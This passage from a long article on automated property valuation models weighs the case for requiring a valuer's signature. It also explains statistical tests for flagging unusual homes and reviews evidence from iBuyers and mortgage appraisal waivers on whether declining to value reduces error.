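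The valuation profession has an interest in requiring a valuer's signature. American home appraisal is worth $11.3 billion a year, according to Teikari and colleagues, and Pullinger and Rowlands list the "future security of the profession" alongside the public's benefit among the aims of RICS's rules. AVM vendors have the opposite interest. Neither side's motives settle whether the signature should be required, but they are a reason to ask which protections only a qualified valuer can provide. Lenders can often leave the valuer out if banking rules allow it, but they can't then describe the result as a valuation under IVSC's standards.

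### Accountability, inspection and redress

Supporters reply that a named valuer has a reason to say no. A surveyor who approves a bad estimate for the farmhouse risks a complaint, a claim and their membership of RICS, while a loan officer who declines it risks only a commission. A lender can give an independent employee the power to refuse exceptions, but it can also overrule or replace that employee. It can't overrule a professional body's disciplinary rules, although it may still choose which valuers get its business.

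A valuer can also explain a value under questioning. Teikari and colleagues argue that AVMs don't suit regulated settings that require documented reasons, because they produce values without explaining them. But a written explanation doesn't prove that a value is accurate, and a good back-test can show that a model is accurate even if nobody can explain each estimate. Holding a valuer accountable is also unfair, and probably ineffective, if the AVM's vendor withholds the information needed to spot mistakes. Surveyors seem aware of this risk. In RICS's *PGP Report* (2026), members of its valuation panel asked for practical guidance on governance, data quality and professional liability as the use of AVMs grows.

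For the house with the rotten roof, inspection is a better argument for requiring a valuer. Under TEGOVA's standards, the valuer who signs the report, or a named and qualified person acting for them, must normally see the property, including the interior. A confidence score can't replace that visit. But TEGOVA also allows desk valuations in some circumstances, such as for a whole portfolio, if the report discloses that nobody inspected the property. RICS lets clients request a restricted service based on an AVM's output. A valuer working from a desk won't find the rotten roof unless somebody sends photographs or a survey. The example therefore supports visiting homes whose condition is unknown, but gives little reason to require a valuer's signature without a visit.

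A lender that loses money through a careless valuation has much stronger legal redress against a valuer than against the vendor of a typical AVM. A valuer owes a duty to the client, and many professional associations require members to carry indemnity insurance because a claim could exceed everything the valuer owns. The lender therefore has someone to sue who can pay. By contrast, Cotality, an AVM vendor, tells users that its estimate is a general guide, that they must not rely on it as a professional valuation, and that it comes with no warranty of accuracy.

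This protection has gaps. A client generally has to show that the valuer was careless, not just wrong, so nobody would owe compensation for the flat that attracted only one bidder. The borrower may have no claim at all, because the lender is usually the client and TEGOVA tells valuers to exclude liability to third parties in their terms. RICS firms must explain how to contest the use of AI and seek redress, but they owe that explanation to clients, who usually don't include the borrower.

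A lender could also negotiate a warranty that gives it redress against the vendor. A vendor with a good back-test might agree to cover losses on ordinary suburban houses for less than the cost of having a valuer review each one, but it would be far less likely to cover the chapel.

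## Can a test for unusual assets find the ones a model gets wrong?

Lenders would be safer if a program could automatically identify the converted chapel as unusual. The chapel is an out-of-distribution asset, meaning its characteristics differ markedly from those in the data used to build and test the model. A test for such assets compares a home's recorded characteristics with those of homes already sold. It doesn't need the home's sale price, so a lender can run it before relying on an estimate.

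A lender wants to know how wrong an estimate is, but a test for unusual homes measures only how unusual the home is. The test can miss an ordinary-looking home that the model values badly, and it can flag an odd home that the model values well because the oddity hardly affects the price.

### Five ways to measure how unusual a home is

The simplest test is a range check. It accepts a home only if every characteristic lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data:

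minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every characteristic j

A range check flags a home if any of its characteristics falls outside the range in the data, so it catches a farmhouse on twelve acres if no home in the data has more than two. But it ignores combinations of characteristics, as Meyer and Pebesma (2021) point out in *Predicting into unknown space?*. A cottage of 60 square metres on 1.8 acres passes if the data include some homes that small and some plots that large, even if no small home had a large plot. Range checks also miss gaps. If the data include one castle, any home between the largest ordinary house and the castle in size passes the check on size. An ordinary home has about a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range of 1,000 similar sales on any one characteristic, so a check on 30 characteristics could flag up to 6% of ordinary homes.

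Mahalanobis distance takes account of how characteristics vary together:

D = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ holds the average of each characteristic, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. For two characteristics with a correlation of r, where z₁ and z₂ are a home's distances from the two averages in standard deviations, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

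Suppose floor area and number of bedrooms have a correlation of 0.8. A home that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6 from the average home. An equally large home with bedrooms 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of 4.7, although a range check would treat the two alike. The test can fail when the data contain separate groups of homes, because it measures distance from a single overall average. If the data consist of small city flats and large country houses, a home halfway between them gets a distance near zero, even if no similar home has ever sold.

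Measuring the distance to the nearest training sale solves that problem:

d = minᵢ √( Σⱼ (zⱼ − zᵢⱼ)² )

Here zᵢⱼ is characteristic j of past sale i, also in standard deviations. The result depends heavily on which characteristics the modeller includes, because a dozen that hardly affect the price can outweigh the two or three that do. If the past sales include even one castle, the next castle will also seem ordinary because it is close to that sale. Using the distance to the tenth or fiftieth nearest sale instead avoids this.

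An isolation forest works by random cuts. The program picks a characteristic and a cut point at random, keeps the homes on the same side as the one it is testing, and repeats this until that home is alone. Unusual homes need fewer cuts. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts over many trees and c is the number that a typical home would need, about 10.2 in samples of 256. A home that is alone after five cuts scores 0.71, and one that needs eleven scores 0.48. Because the cuts are random, a characteristic that doesn't affect the price counts as much as one that does.

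The last test trains M models and measures how much their estimates disagree:

s = √( (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))² )

Here fₘ(x) is one model's estimate and f̄(x) is the average of all the models' estimates. This measure did well on Oslo apartments, but it can fail far from the training data. Tree-based models all price a castle like the largest ordinary houses, so they can agree closely on a value that is much too low. Meyer and Pebesma illustrate this with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its ranges stay equally wide however far a case lies beyond the training data.

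Most of these tests produce a score, so the lender still has to choose a cut-off. One way is to compare a home's score with the scores of n held-out homes, using a formula that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) review in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*:

p = (1 + number of held-out homes scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 199 held-out homes score at least as high as the new one, the new home's p-value is 5/200, or 0.025. A lender that declines every home with a p-value of 0.05 or less will decline at most 5% of ordinary homes on average. That limits false alarms, but it doesn't determine how many unusual homes the test catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 homes are unusual and the test catches 80 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary homes, or about 495, then 86% of the homes it flags are ordinary.

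Wu and colleagues focus mainly on cases that are unusual only given their other characteristics. For example, four bathrooms are common in a mansion but very unusual in a small flat. Their method therefore gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new case in other respects.

### Features that nobody recorded

None of these tests can detect a feature the records omit, such as the rotten roof. The chapel also looks ordinary if the records describe it as a detached house of 180 square metres. Meyer and Pebesma accept this limit, regarding similarity to the training data as a precondition for a reliable estimate but "in no way" a guarantee of one.

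Programs can make this worse by filling in missing facts. If the farmhouse's land area is missing and the program assumes a typical value, such as one acre, the home looks more ordinary than it is. A lender can avoid this by running the test before the program fills any gaps and treating a missing field as a reason for suspicion.

### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma developed a more careful distance test for ecology, where researchers often train a model on a few field sites and use it to map a whole continent. They call the places where the model's tested accuracy should hold its area of applicability. The test measures similarity in characteristics, not kilometres, and they expect it to work on data that have nothing to do with maps. Applied to homes, it has five steps:

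1. Rescale each characteristic by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply it by its importance to the model, such as how much the model's error rises when someone shuffles that characteristic among the sales.
3. Measure the distance d from the new home to the nearest training sale.
4. Divide d by the average distance between all pairs of training sales. The result is the dissimilarity index, or DI.
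5. Calculate the same index for every training sale, and use those values to set a threshold.

The fifth step relies on cross-validation, in which the modeller divides the sales into groups called folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the others. For each training sale, the program measures the distance to the nearest sale in a different fold. The threshold is then

Q₇₅ + 1.5 × (Q₇₅ − Q₂₅)

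where Q₂₅ and Q₇₅ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of those indexes. It marks roughly the greatest dissimilarity at which anyone has tested the model, leaving out a few extreme cases. Beyond it, the model's average error in testing says little about a new estimate.

In an invented example, a model uses only floor area and land area. Floor area has a standard deviation of 40 square metres and an importance of 3, and land area has a standard deviation of 0.4 acres and an importance of 1. The average distance between two training sales is 3.8. The percentiles are 0.05 and 0.17, so the threshold is 0.17 + 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.35.

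For the small cottage, the nearest sale is a home of 75 square metres on one acre. The two differ by 15 square metres in floor area, which becomes 3 × 15/40 = 1.125, and by 0.8 acres in land area, which becomes 0.8/0.4 = 2. The distance is √(1.125² + 2²) = 2.29 and the index is 2.29/3.8 = 0.60, or 1.7 times the threshold.

| Home as recorded | Nearest training sale | DI | DI ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
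| Ordinary house, 130 m², 0.5 acres | 126 m², 0.45 acres | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Small cottage, 60 m², 1.8 acres | 75 m², 1 acre | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Farmhouse, 180 m², 12 acres | 176 m², 2 acres | 6.6 | 19 |
| Chapel, 180 m², 0.3 acres | 178 m², 0.3 acres | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The test flags the cottage, which a range check would pass. But it gives the chapel the lowest score, because the chapel's recorded size almost matches that of a sold house.

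Meyer and Pebesma tried the method on 972 artificial mapping tasks, for which they knew the true value everywhere in Europe. Inside the area of applicability, the model's error was on average about the same as in cross-validation. Outside, it was much larger. In one task with values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.44 outside. In that task, the index correlated at 0.71 with the actual errors, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement among the trees followed a quite different pattern from the errors.

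These tasks favoured a distance test because the model had all the facts that determined the outcome. House prices also depend on facts a model may lack, such as who bids and the condition of the roof. Even in the artificial tasks, when Meyer and Pebesma used the index to predict the size of errors inside the area, it explained only 21% of the variation on average. Distance therefore seems better for identifying homes outside the area than for ranking those inside it by likely error.

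The boundary also depends on how the modeller chooses the cross-validation folds. In another artificial task, the training points lay in 50 tight clusters. With random folds, the cross-validation error was 0.019 and the area of applicability was small. When each cluster stayed together in one fold, the error was 0.036 and the area was much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so the cross-validation error roughly matched the true error in each case. Housing estates also form clusters, so with random folds a house's nearest sale may be a near-identical house next door, which makes both the error and the threshold very small. A vendor should not advertise the low error from random folds together with the larger area from keeping clusters whole.

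The threshold is partly a convention. In a preprint of the same work, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) used the 95th percentile of the training indexes, which gave a threshold of 0.59 in the first task instead of 0.64. The index also treats a home with one similar sale the same as a home with hundreds. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by also counting the training cases within the threshold distance.

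### Marking land values as speculative

The PLACES lab at Boston University uses the area of applicability in a model that estimates the market value of vacant land across the contiguous United States. The model uses millions of sales from 2000 to 2021 and is meant to help people plan conservation. As the lab explains in *Uncertainty*, it divides each parcel's dissimilarity index by the threshold. A ratio of 1 or less means that the parcel is similar enough to the training sales for users to trust the model's estimated errors. A ratio above 1 means that the estimate has weak statistical support and users should treat it as speculative. By that rule, the estimates for the small cottage and the farmhouse in the invented example would both be speculative.

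The PLACES lab supplies maps of the ratio as well as maps of land values, according to its *Raster data*. A conservation group can therefore discard the speculative values, but it can also overlook the ratio maps and use every value. Because the ratio is continuous, users can choose a stricter limit than 1. They can also compare the estimates on either side of 1 with later sale prices to see whether the speculative ones are less accurate.

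The PLACES lab combines this test with written limits. Its *Parcel types* requires vacant parcels to have no detected building, no recorded building value and no land-use code that indicates a building. One reason is that a building's value often depends on features the lab can't observe consistently across the country. A distance test couldn't detect those features either, so excluding buildings altogether is safer.

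### Predicting the error instead

Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Locus*. Their method ignores whether a home is unusual and predicts how large the model's error will be. It leaves the AVM unchanged and works as follows:

1. Run the AVM on sales that were not in its training data, record the size of each error, and divide these sales into two halves.
2. Use the first half to train a second model that predicts the full spread of possible errors for any home.
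3. Use the second half to check those predictions, by finding the percentile at which each actual error fell in its predicted spread.
4. Find the percentile that was high enough to cover 90% of the actual errors, and use it to set an upper bound on the error for each new home.
5. Decline the home if its bound exceeds the largest error that the user will tolerate.

Suppose the second model predicts a 90% chance that a home's error will be below $60,000 and a 95% chance that it will be below $75,000. If the second model were accurate, the bound would be $60,000. But if the check finds that 90% of actual errors fall below the predicted 95th percentile, the bound becomes $75,000. A lender with a tolerance of $70,000 would then decline the automated valuation.

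In symbols, Z is the actual error, U is the bound, τ is the tolerance and α is the permitted share of misses, here 10%. The guarantee is

P(Z > τ and U ≤ τ) ≤ α

The guarantee covers the share of all homes that the lender both accepts and values with an error above the tolerance. If a home is accepted, its bound is no higher than the tolerance, so an error above the tolerance is also above the bound. The conformal step ensures that errors exceed their bounds at most 10% of the time, so this share is at most 10%.

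The 10% limit applies to all homes, not just accepted ones, so out of 1,000 homes the guarantee allows an average of 100 to be accepted with large errors. If the lender accepts only 150, 100 of those could have large errors without breaking the guarantee. People could easily mistake this for the much stronger promise that at most 10% of accepted homes have large errors. Barreto and colleagues do expect the rate among accepted homes to stay near or below 10%, but that depends on how well the second model predicts errors.

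They also offer a way to choose a cut-off that guarantees a maximum rate of large errors among accepted homes, with a stated level of confidence, but it needs a great deal of data. With 2,161 extra sales and 95% confidence, their formula can't guarantee a rate below about 16%, even if the lender accepts every home and none has a large error. A lender would probably do better to choose a cut-off on one set of sales and test it on another, using the same upper bound as for a written segment.

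### Unusual homes and wrong estimates in King County

Barreto and colleagues tested Locus on 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, the area around Seattle. They used 40% of the sales to train a random forest, 40% to build Locus, 10% to choose cut-offs and 10% for the final test. They give six of the test homes as examples, with a tolerance of $70,000:

| Estimate | Sale price | Error | Isolation forest | Locus bound | Locus decision |
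|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,359,000 | $3,567,000 | $1,208,000 | Unusual | $1,277,000 | Decline |
| $1,649,000 | $2,200,000 | $551,000 | Ordinary | $555,000 | Decline |
| $338,000 | $150,000 | $188,000 | Unusual | $189,000 | Decline |
| $218,000 | $215,000 | $3,000 | Unusual | $68,000 | Accept |
| $208,000 | $220,000 | $12,000 | Unusual | $44,000 | Accept |
| $306,000 | $319,000 | $13,000 | Ordinary | $67,000 | Accept |

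The isolation forest scored the second home as ordinary, but the valuation model undervalued it by $551,000. The forest scored the fourth and fifth as unusual, but the valuation model was within $12,000 on both. For the third home, a separate model predicted that prices of similar homes would have a standard deviation of only about $17,000, yet the valuation model's estimate was more than twice the sale price. A score that measures only price variation will not reveal such an error.

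Locus made the right decision on all six, but these are illustrations and give little evidence of how often it does so. The full test gives more. Barreto and colleagues set the tolerance so that about 30% of all estimates had large errors. They then chose a cut-off for each method that should accept about 70% of homes, and repeated the experiment 30 times with different random splits. The table gives the median results. The last column is approximate, calculated from the other figures.

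| Method | Homes accepted | Large errors among accepted | Large errors among declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining nothing | 100% | 30% | – |
| Isolation forest | 72% | 34.8% | 18% |
| Price-variance score | 81% | 26.6% | 44% |
| Locus | 71% | 18.8% | 58% |

Locus did much better than the alternatives, catching about 55% of the large errors while declining 29% of homes. The comparison slightly favors Locus, because the price-variance score accepted about 70% of homes when the researchers chose its cut-off but 81% in the final test. If the score had declined as many homes as Locus, though, it would have caught as many large errors only if about 85% of the extra homes had them, which seems unlikely.

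The isolation forest did worse than declining nothing, which is surprising because even a useless test should leave the rate near 30%. This may be because Barreto and colleagues measured errors in dollars. Some unusual homes are cheap, and errors on cheap homes tend to be small in dollars. A reversed score would also produce this pattern. The software library scikit-learn gives its highest isolation-forest scores to the most ordinary cases, so a rule that accepts low scores would keep the oddest homes. That is only a possibility, but a lender should repeat the comparison on its own sales before giving up on outlier tests. The safer conclusion is that measuring how unusual a home is makes a poor substitute for predicting the error.

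Even with Locus, nearly one accepted home in five had a large error. Barreto and colleagues also tried the stricter rule that comes with the guarantee, accepting a home only if its 90% bound was within the tolerance. Under this rule, only 4% to 6% of accepted homes had large errors, but just 12% to 16% of homes were accepted. A lender with that tolerance would have needed another way to value about six homes in seven.

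The way error is measured also affects which homes Locus declines. A tolerance of $70,000 is about 3% of the price of a $2.2 million home but 47% for a $150,000 one, so Locus will tend to decline expensive homes. This measure also counts underestimates as errors, and of the three bad estimates among the six examples, only the third was too high. Locus can use any single-number measure of loss, so a mortgage lender could train it on percentage overvaluation instead.

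### Combining the two kinds of test

Locus can partly allow for features that nobody recorded, because they affect the model's past errors. In the earlier example, the model values 100 old houses at $380,000 each, which is $80,000 too high for the 20 with rotten roofs. With enough past sales of such houses, Locus would estimate that one in five has an error of $80,000, so it would set the 90% bound at $80,000 and decline all 100. An outlier test would not flag any of them. But Locus can't identify which 20 have rotten roofs, so it also declines the 80 houses that the model valued fairly well.

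Locus needs past errors on similar homes to identify those a model gets wrong. In the King County test, Barreto and colleagues divided the sales at random, so every kind of home in the test probably also appeared in the data used to build Locus. The results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a truly new kind of asset. Like an ordinary confidence score, Locus may treat a lender's first converted chapel as a large house. A distance test needs no past errors, so it can still flag such a building if some recorded characteristic sets it apart.

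Research on other tasks also suggests that lenders need two tests. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) studied programs that sort cases into classes. They recommend deciding when to decline by using a score that estimates the total expected loss, measured the same way as the user's own loss. A measure of disagreement among models worked best for spotting out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike the training data. They did not study prices, but an AVM has much the same two jobs.

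The easiest way to combine the tests is to accept a home only if it passes both:

DI ÷ threshold ≤ 1 and U ≤ τ

Adding the distance test can't break Locus's guarantee, since declining more homes never increases the number accepted with large errors. But it can raise the large-error rate among accepted homes. Suppose Locus accepts 713 of 1,000 homes, and 134 of them, or 18.8%, have large errors. If the distance test declines 50 more, of which only five have large errors, the rate rises to 129 out of 663, or 19.5%. The lender would also pay for 50 more valuations. A loose distance limit therefore makes sense, so that the test declines only homes far from the data and the rest are accepted or declined based on their predicted error.

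Barreto and colleagues offer a subtler combination. Their second model produces many plausible error distributions for each home. The program measures the distance to the home's 50th nearest sale and, if that distance is large, uses one of the more pessimistic distributions, which raises the bound. In King County this made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because few of the test homes were far from the data. The large-error rate went from 18.8% to 19.3% with one kind of second model and from 19.2% to 19.0% with another. But if all the plausible distributions for the chapel are ones that would suit a large house, even the most pessimistic will give a bound that is too low. Refusing to value homes very far from the data seems safer than raising the bound.

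A lender can check how well its tests detect new kinds of home by treating a familiar kind as new. It could remove every farmhouse from the training and calibration data, rebuild both tests, and count how many farmhouses each one declines. It could then do the same with flats above shops or homes on large plots. Meyer and Pebesma do something similar when they group training cases by their characteristics and hold out whole groups at a time. This works only for kinds of home that the records identify. If the records don't show which homes are converted chapels, the lender would have to ask owners what their buildings used to be before it could withhold them.

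## Does declining to value reduce error in practice?

Withholding farmhouses from a model shows how its tests would have handled old sales. A lender would need a controlled trial to find out whether declining reduces error in use. It could use the model's values for a random sample of the homes its rule declines and compare them with appraisers' values for the other declined homes. It could also send a random sample of the accepted homes to appraisers to see whether the rule accepts too many.

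A trial that randomly assigned who valued each home would be the strongest evidence. Records of what firms and lenders have actually done come next. They involve real owners and real money, but the homes a firm turned down differ from the ones it took. Simulations replay decisions on past sales and rely on assumptions about how owners would have responded. Back-tests are weaker still, since they compare estimates with prices and involve no decisions. Vendors mostly offer back-tests because they are the easiest to run.

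### Back-tests by confidence band

A back-test can show whether errors grow as confidence falls, as they did in AVMetrics' South Carolina test. With an FSD cut-off of 12, the average error was 5.3% for the accepted homes, compared with about 7.8% for all homes. But the test didn't measure how accurately people would have valued the 23.6% of homes above the cut-off. The average error across all homes would be 5.9% if people valued those homes with an average error of 8%, but it would stay at about 7.8% if they did no better than the model.

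Rating agencies have a reason to run such tests independently, because they rate mortgage-backed bonds. *Clear Capital Stands Out Among AVM Vendors* (Ivey, 2019) reports that Fitch tested AVMs from five vendors in 2019 and found Clear Capital's the most accurate. Fitch reduces uncertain values by a percentage that depends on the FSD, rather than declining them. HouseCanary, another vendor, objects that Fitch's results left out hit rates, and says that a vendor can easily look more accurate by valuing only homes with plenty of data in uniform neighbourhoods.

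In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 homes, vendor A values 500 and gets 92% of them within 10% of the sale price. Vendor B values the same 500 plus 400 more, and gets 86% of its 900 within 10%. If B is as accurate as A on the 500 shared homes, its lower overall rate comes entirely from the 400 homes that A declined, and B still gets 314 of those within 10%. Whether those 400 values are worth having depends on what an appraiser would charge and how much closer the appraiser would get. A fair test therefore compares vendors on the same homes and reports the declined homes separately.

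Some vendors now publish results by confidence band. Andrew Gadsden's *How AVM Confidence Scoring Works* describes a British model, Meridian, that sorts its estimates into four bands, which the vendor attributes to Fitch:

| Band | FSD | Vendor's example of a lender's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 5% | – |
| B | Above 5% and up to 10% | Accept for remortgages and small loans relative to value |
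| C | Above 10% and up to 20% | Desk review or a second model |
| D | Above 20% | Physical valuation |

In the vendor's latest back-test of 147,239 sales in England and Wales, no estimate qualified for band A, so a lender whose policy accepted only band A would have declined every home. The bands are based on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and a vendor can use Fitch's cut-offs without Fitch having checked its FSDs.

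### How a back-test can flatter a rule

Whether declining appears to reduce error can depend on the benchmark. Andrew Gadsden's *Technical Summary* says that matching surveyors' opinions is much easier than matching sale prices, since a surveyor's value is itself an estimate, typically 5% to 10% away from the eventual price. It adds that Hometrack's figure of about 80% of values within 10% is based on surveyors' valuations, so it is not directly comparable with figures based on sale prices. Gadsden competes with Hometrack, but the general point is sound, and it matters even more for assessing declining than for assessing accuracy. If the surveyor's value counts as the truth, surveyors have zero error by definition, so every home the model passes to a surveyor improves the whole-system error, however bad the surveyor's value is.

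The listing price causes a different problem, because models that use it, such as Zillow's, are much more accurate for listed homes. Suppose a lender tests a model on 1,000 sales, and the average error is 2% for the half with a listing price in the data and 8% for the other half. The model gives the first half higher confidence scores, so a cut-off that accepts only those homes reduces the average error from 5% to 2%. But the scores mostly reflect whether a home was listed, and almost no home-equity borrowers have listed their homes. If the lender uses the same cut-off for home-equity loans, the model will decline to value nearly every home, and loosening the cut-off to restore the hit rate will mean accepting homes with an average error of 8%.

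Back-tests also leave out homes that don't sell. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, found that in five American housing markets, slightly less than half of listings sold within three months and only 70% within a year. If odd homes are slower to sell, a back-test contains too few of them. Suppose an area has 1,000 ordinary homes and 100 odd ones on the market, and 80% of the ordinary homes sell during the test but only 40% of the odd ones. The odd homes are then 9.1% of the market but only 4.8% of the test. A rule that declines exactly the odd homes would appear to need 48 appraisals per 1,000 homes instead of 91. If the model errs by 5% on ordinary homes and 20% on odd ones, the test would also show an average error of 5.7% instead of 6.4%.

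The kind of sale matters as well. Gadsden's full-set figures include repossessions, buy-to-lets and transfers between companies, and the vendor reports its headline figure separately. There may be good reasons to leave out a transfer at an artificial price. But a lender that will have to repossess homes should want to know how accurately the model values repossessions.

Published estimates can even influence the prices that testers later use to check them. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) models a market in which people value a home partly by their own judgement and partly by an algorithm's estimate. If they give the estimate a weight of α and it is wrong by an amount z, the sale price moves by α × z on average. A back-test therefore records an error of only

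(1 − α) × z

If a published estimate has a weight of 0.3 in the sale price, an estimate that is $40,000 too high raises the price by $12,000, and a test against that price shows an error of only $28,000. The effect is probably strongest where buyers have little other information about value, as with a converted chapel. The model would then appear more accurate than it is on the homes it should decline to value. A lender's private model is less affected because buyers never see its estimates.

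### When the owner knows more than the model

These tests all weight overestimates and underestimates equally, but overestimates matter more to a company that makes offers based on a model, because owners can refuse low offers. An owner who knows the roof is rotten accepts an offer that ignores the damage, while an owner who has just replaced the roof turns down an offer that ignores the improvement. The company ends up buying the homes its model overvalued, a problem economists call adverse selection.

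Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ, and the company offers 5% less than the estimate, with every percentage measured against the home's true value. Each owner knows that value and sells only if the offer exceeds it, which happens when the error e is above 5%. The company's average overpayment is then

E[ e | e > 5% ] − 5%

| Standard deviation of the model's error | Offers that owners accept | Average overpayment |
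|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 31% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 40% | 14.3% |

In a back-test, the average error would be zero in every row. But the company overpays in every row, and owners of hard-to-value homes accept its offers most often. If it makes equal numbers of offers on homes in the first and last rows, the hard-to-value homes make up 72% of its purchases, and it overpays by 11% on average. Declining to bid on those homes reduces the average overpayment to 2.6%. Adverse selection therefore makes declining more valuable than it appears in a back-test, but it also causes a loss on the homes the company still buys, which the back-test doesn't show. The example is harsh, since many owners will take less than their home is worth in order to sell quickly.

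Helgaker, Oust and Pollestad, in *Adverse selection in iBuyer business models*, simulated an iBuyer in Oslo using 84,905 apartment sales. They trained three AVMs on 80% of the sales and wrote simple purchasing rules based on how accurate the models had been on different kinds of apartment in the training data. For the remaining 20%, they assumed that owners were more likely to accept bids that were too high, which greatly reduced the company's average resale profit. The purchasing rules recovered about one percentage point of profit per apartment, but most of the reduction remained. The rules resemble a written perimeter because they exclude whole groups of apartments.

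Pollestad and Oust tested a finer filter in a simulation using more than 50,000 Oslo apartment sales from 2016 to 2022. An investor bids on apartments with the help of an AVM and wants to avoid those whose estimates are least certain. The simulation compared three ways of choosing:

- picking apartments at random
- having people judge which of the model's estimates were uncertain
- using the model's own measure of uncertainty

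The model's uncertainty measure identified uncertain estimates better than people did, and it produced higher potential profit margins and purchase ratios. The result held for different sample sizes and models. An analysis of what drove the measure showed that it reflected location patterns.

It makes sense that margins and purchases improved together. An uncertain estimate can hurt an investor in two ways, because a bid that is too high wins an overpriced apartment and a bid that is too low loses a good one. To avoid both, the investor needs only to put the apartments in the right order, from most to least certain. In AI Singapore's article on the method, Pollestad therefore suggests training the uncertainty model to maximise a rank correlation:

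ρ = 1 − 6 × ΣD² / (n(n² − 1))

Here D is the difference between an apartment's predicted and actual rank by size of error, and n is the number of apartments. If the model ranks five apartments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the actual order is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. A score can rank apartments this well and still be wrong about the size of every error.

This is the most direct comparison of a model's judgement with people's on when to decline, and it favours the model. But the apartments had already sold, so the people could not inspect them before bidding, and inspection is the main advantage a person has. The profits are also simulated, since no seller in the data received one of these bids or could refuse it.

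### Firms that buy homes by algorithm

Opendoor, Offerpad and a few other companies, known as iBuyers, use an AVM to make a cash offer within hours, then resell the home. Buchak and colleagues examined their purchases from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. An iBuyer that overvalues a home usually finds out within months, when it sells, whereas a lender that overvalues one may never see a loss.

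To see which homes iBuyers avoid, Buchak and colleagues needed a measure of how hard a home was to price that the iBuyers' own prices couldn't affect. They fitted a regression to sales from 2006 to 2012, before any iBuyer existed, and recorded its error for each home. A second regression predicted the size of that error from the home's characteristics. Homes on large plots, for example, were hard to price, perhaps because the land might have development value. A similar model predicted how likely each home was to sell within 90 days.

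Even in areas where they were active, iBuyers bought none of the hardest-to-price 25% of homes. Among homes in the same zip code and calendar quarter, an extra ten percentage points of predicted error reduced the chance of an iBuyer purchase by 0.79 percentage points. The average chance over the whole period was only about 0.60%, so the firms in effect avoided such homes. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on those that were hardest to price, as adverse selection would predict.

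Other parts of this evidence are harder to interpret. Recorded characteristics and local market conditions explained over 80% of the variation in prices in sales involving an iBuyer, compared with 68% in other sales. Buchak and colleagues take this as a sign that iBuyers price by algorithm and that other buyers use information an algorithm misses, such as the view or a neighbour's neglected house. But iBuyers mostly bought newer homes priced between $100,000 and $250,000, and prices for such homes would probably be more predictable whoever bought them.

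The firms had another protection besides declining. They paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, or roughly $9,000 on an average house, and resold for about 1.6% more than other sellers got. Together these gave them a gross margin of about 5% before costs. A buyer with that margin can absorb some overvaluation, but a lender relying on a model's estimate is protected only by the borrower's equity.

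Buchak and colleagues also built a model of the housing market to see how much pricing accuracy matters. When they removed iBuyers' ability to tell good homes from bad ones with the same recorded characteristics, the firms' market share fell from about 5% to just above 1%. According to a Columbia Business School article about this research, a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can attract enough problem homes to make the share collapse. Even with perfect pricing, iBuyers would handle at most about 20% of sales, because a vacant house costs money until it sells. Some of the homes they turn down would therefore be bad purchases however accurate the valuation, so not every refusal avoids a valuation error.

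In a later version of the paper, Buchak and colleagues extend the argument to other goods. Cars are more uniform than houses, easier to price, and quicker to sell, which may help explain why dealers have long bought and resold cars while hardly anyone did the same with homes.

In the purchase records, companies with their own money at stake choose to decline some homes, and they earn less on the hard-to-value homes they buy. The records don't include what an iBuyer would have lost by bidding on every home. Zillow's heavy losses before it left the business in 2021 are suggestive, but falling accuracy and a changing market may both have contributed.

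### Mortgages granted without an appraisal

The largest field record comes from American mortgages. Since 2017, Freddie Mac's Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE) has let lenders skip the appraisal on some loans. The lender submits the price a buyer has agreed to pay or, for a refinancing, an estimate of the home's value. ACE checks this figure using models that include Freddie Mac's own AVM, Home Value Explorer, according to the inspector general for Freddie Mac's regulator (FHFA OIG, 2018). If the figure passes, the lender can skip the appraisal and is no longer liable to Freddie Mac for defects in the property's value or condition. If it doesn't pass, ACE declines to accept it and the lender orders an appraisal.

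Karamon and McManus (2024), in *Lowering Credit Risk*, compared 3.26 million loans that used a waiver with 2.28 million that met the same eligibility rules but had an appraisal. Both researchers work for Freddie Mac, which runs the program. They counted a loan as defaulting if the borrower ever fell at least 90 days behind. Leaving out borrowers who had permission to pause payments during the pandemic, the results were:

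| Comparison | With a waiver | With an appraisal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw default rates | 0.55% | 0.86% | 36% lower |
| Adjusted for borrower and loan | 0.55% | 0.64% | 13.9% lower |
| Also adjusted for hidden selection | – | – | Roughly 6% lower, not distinguishable from zero |

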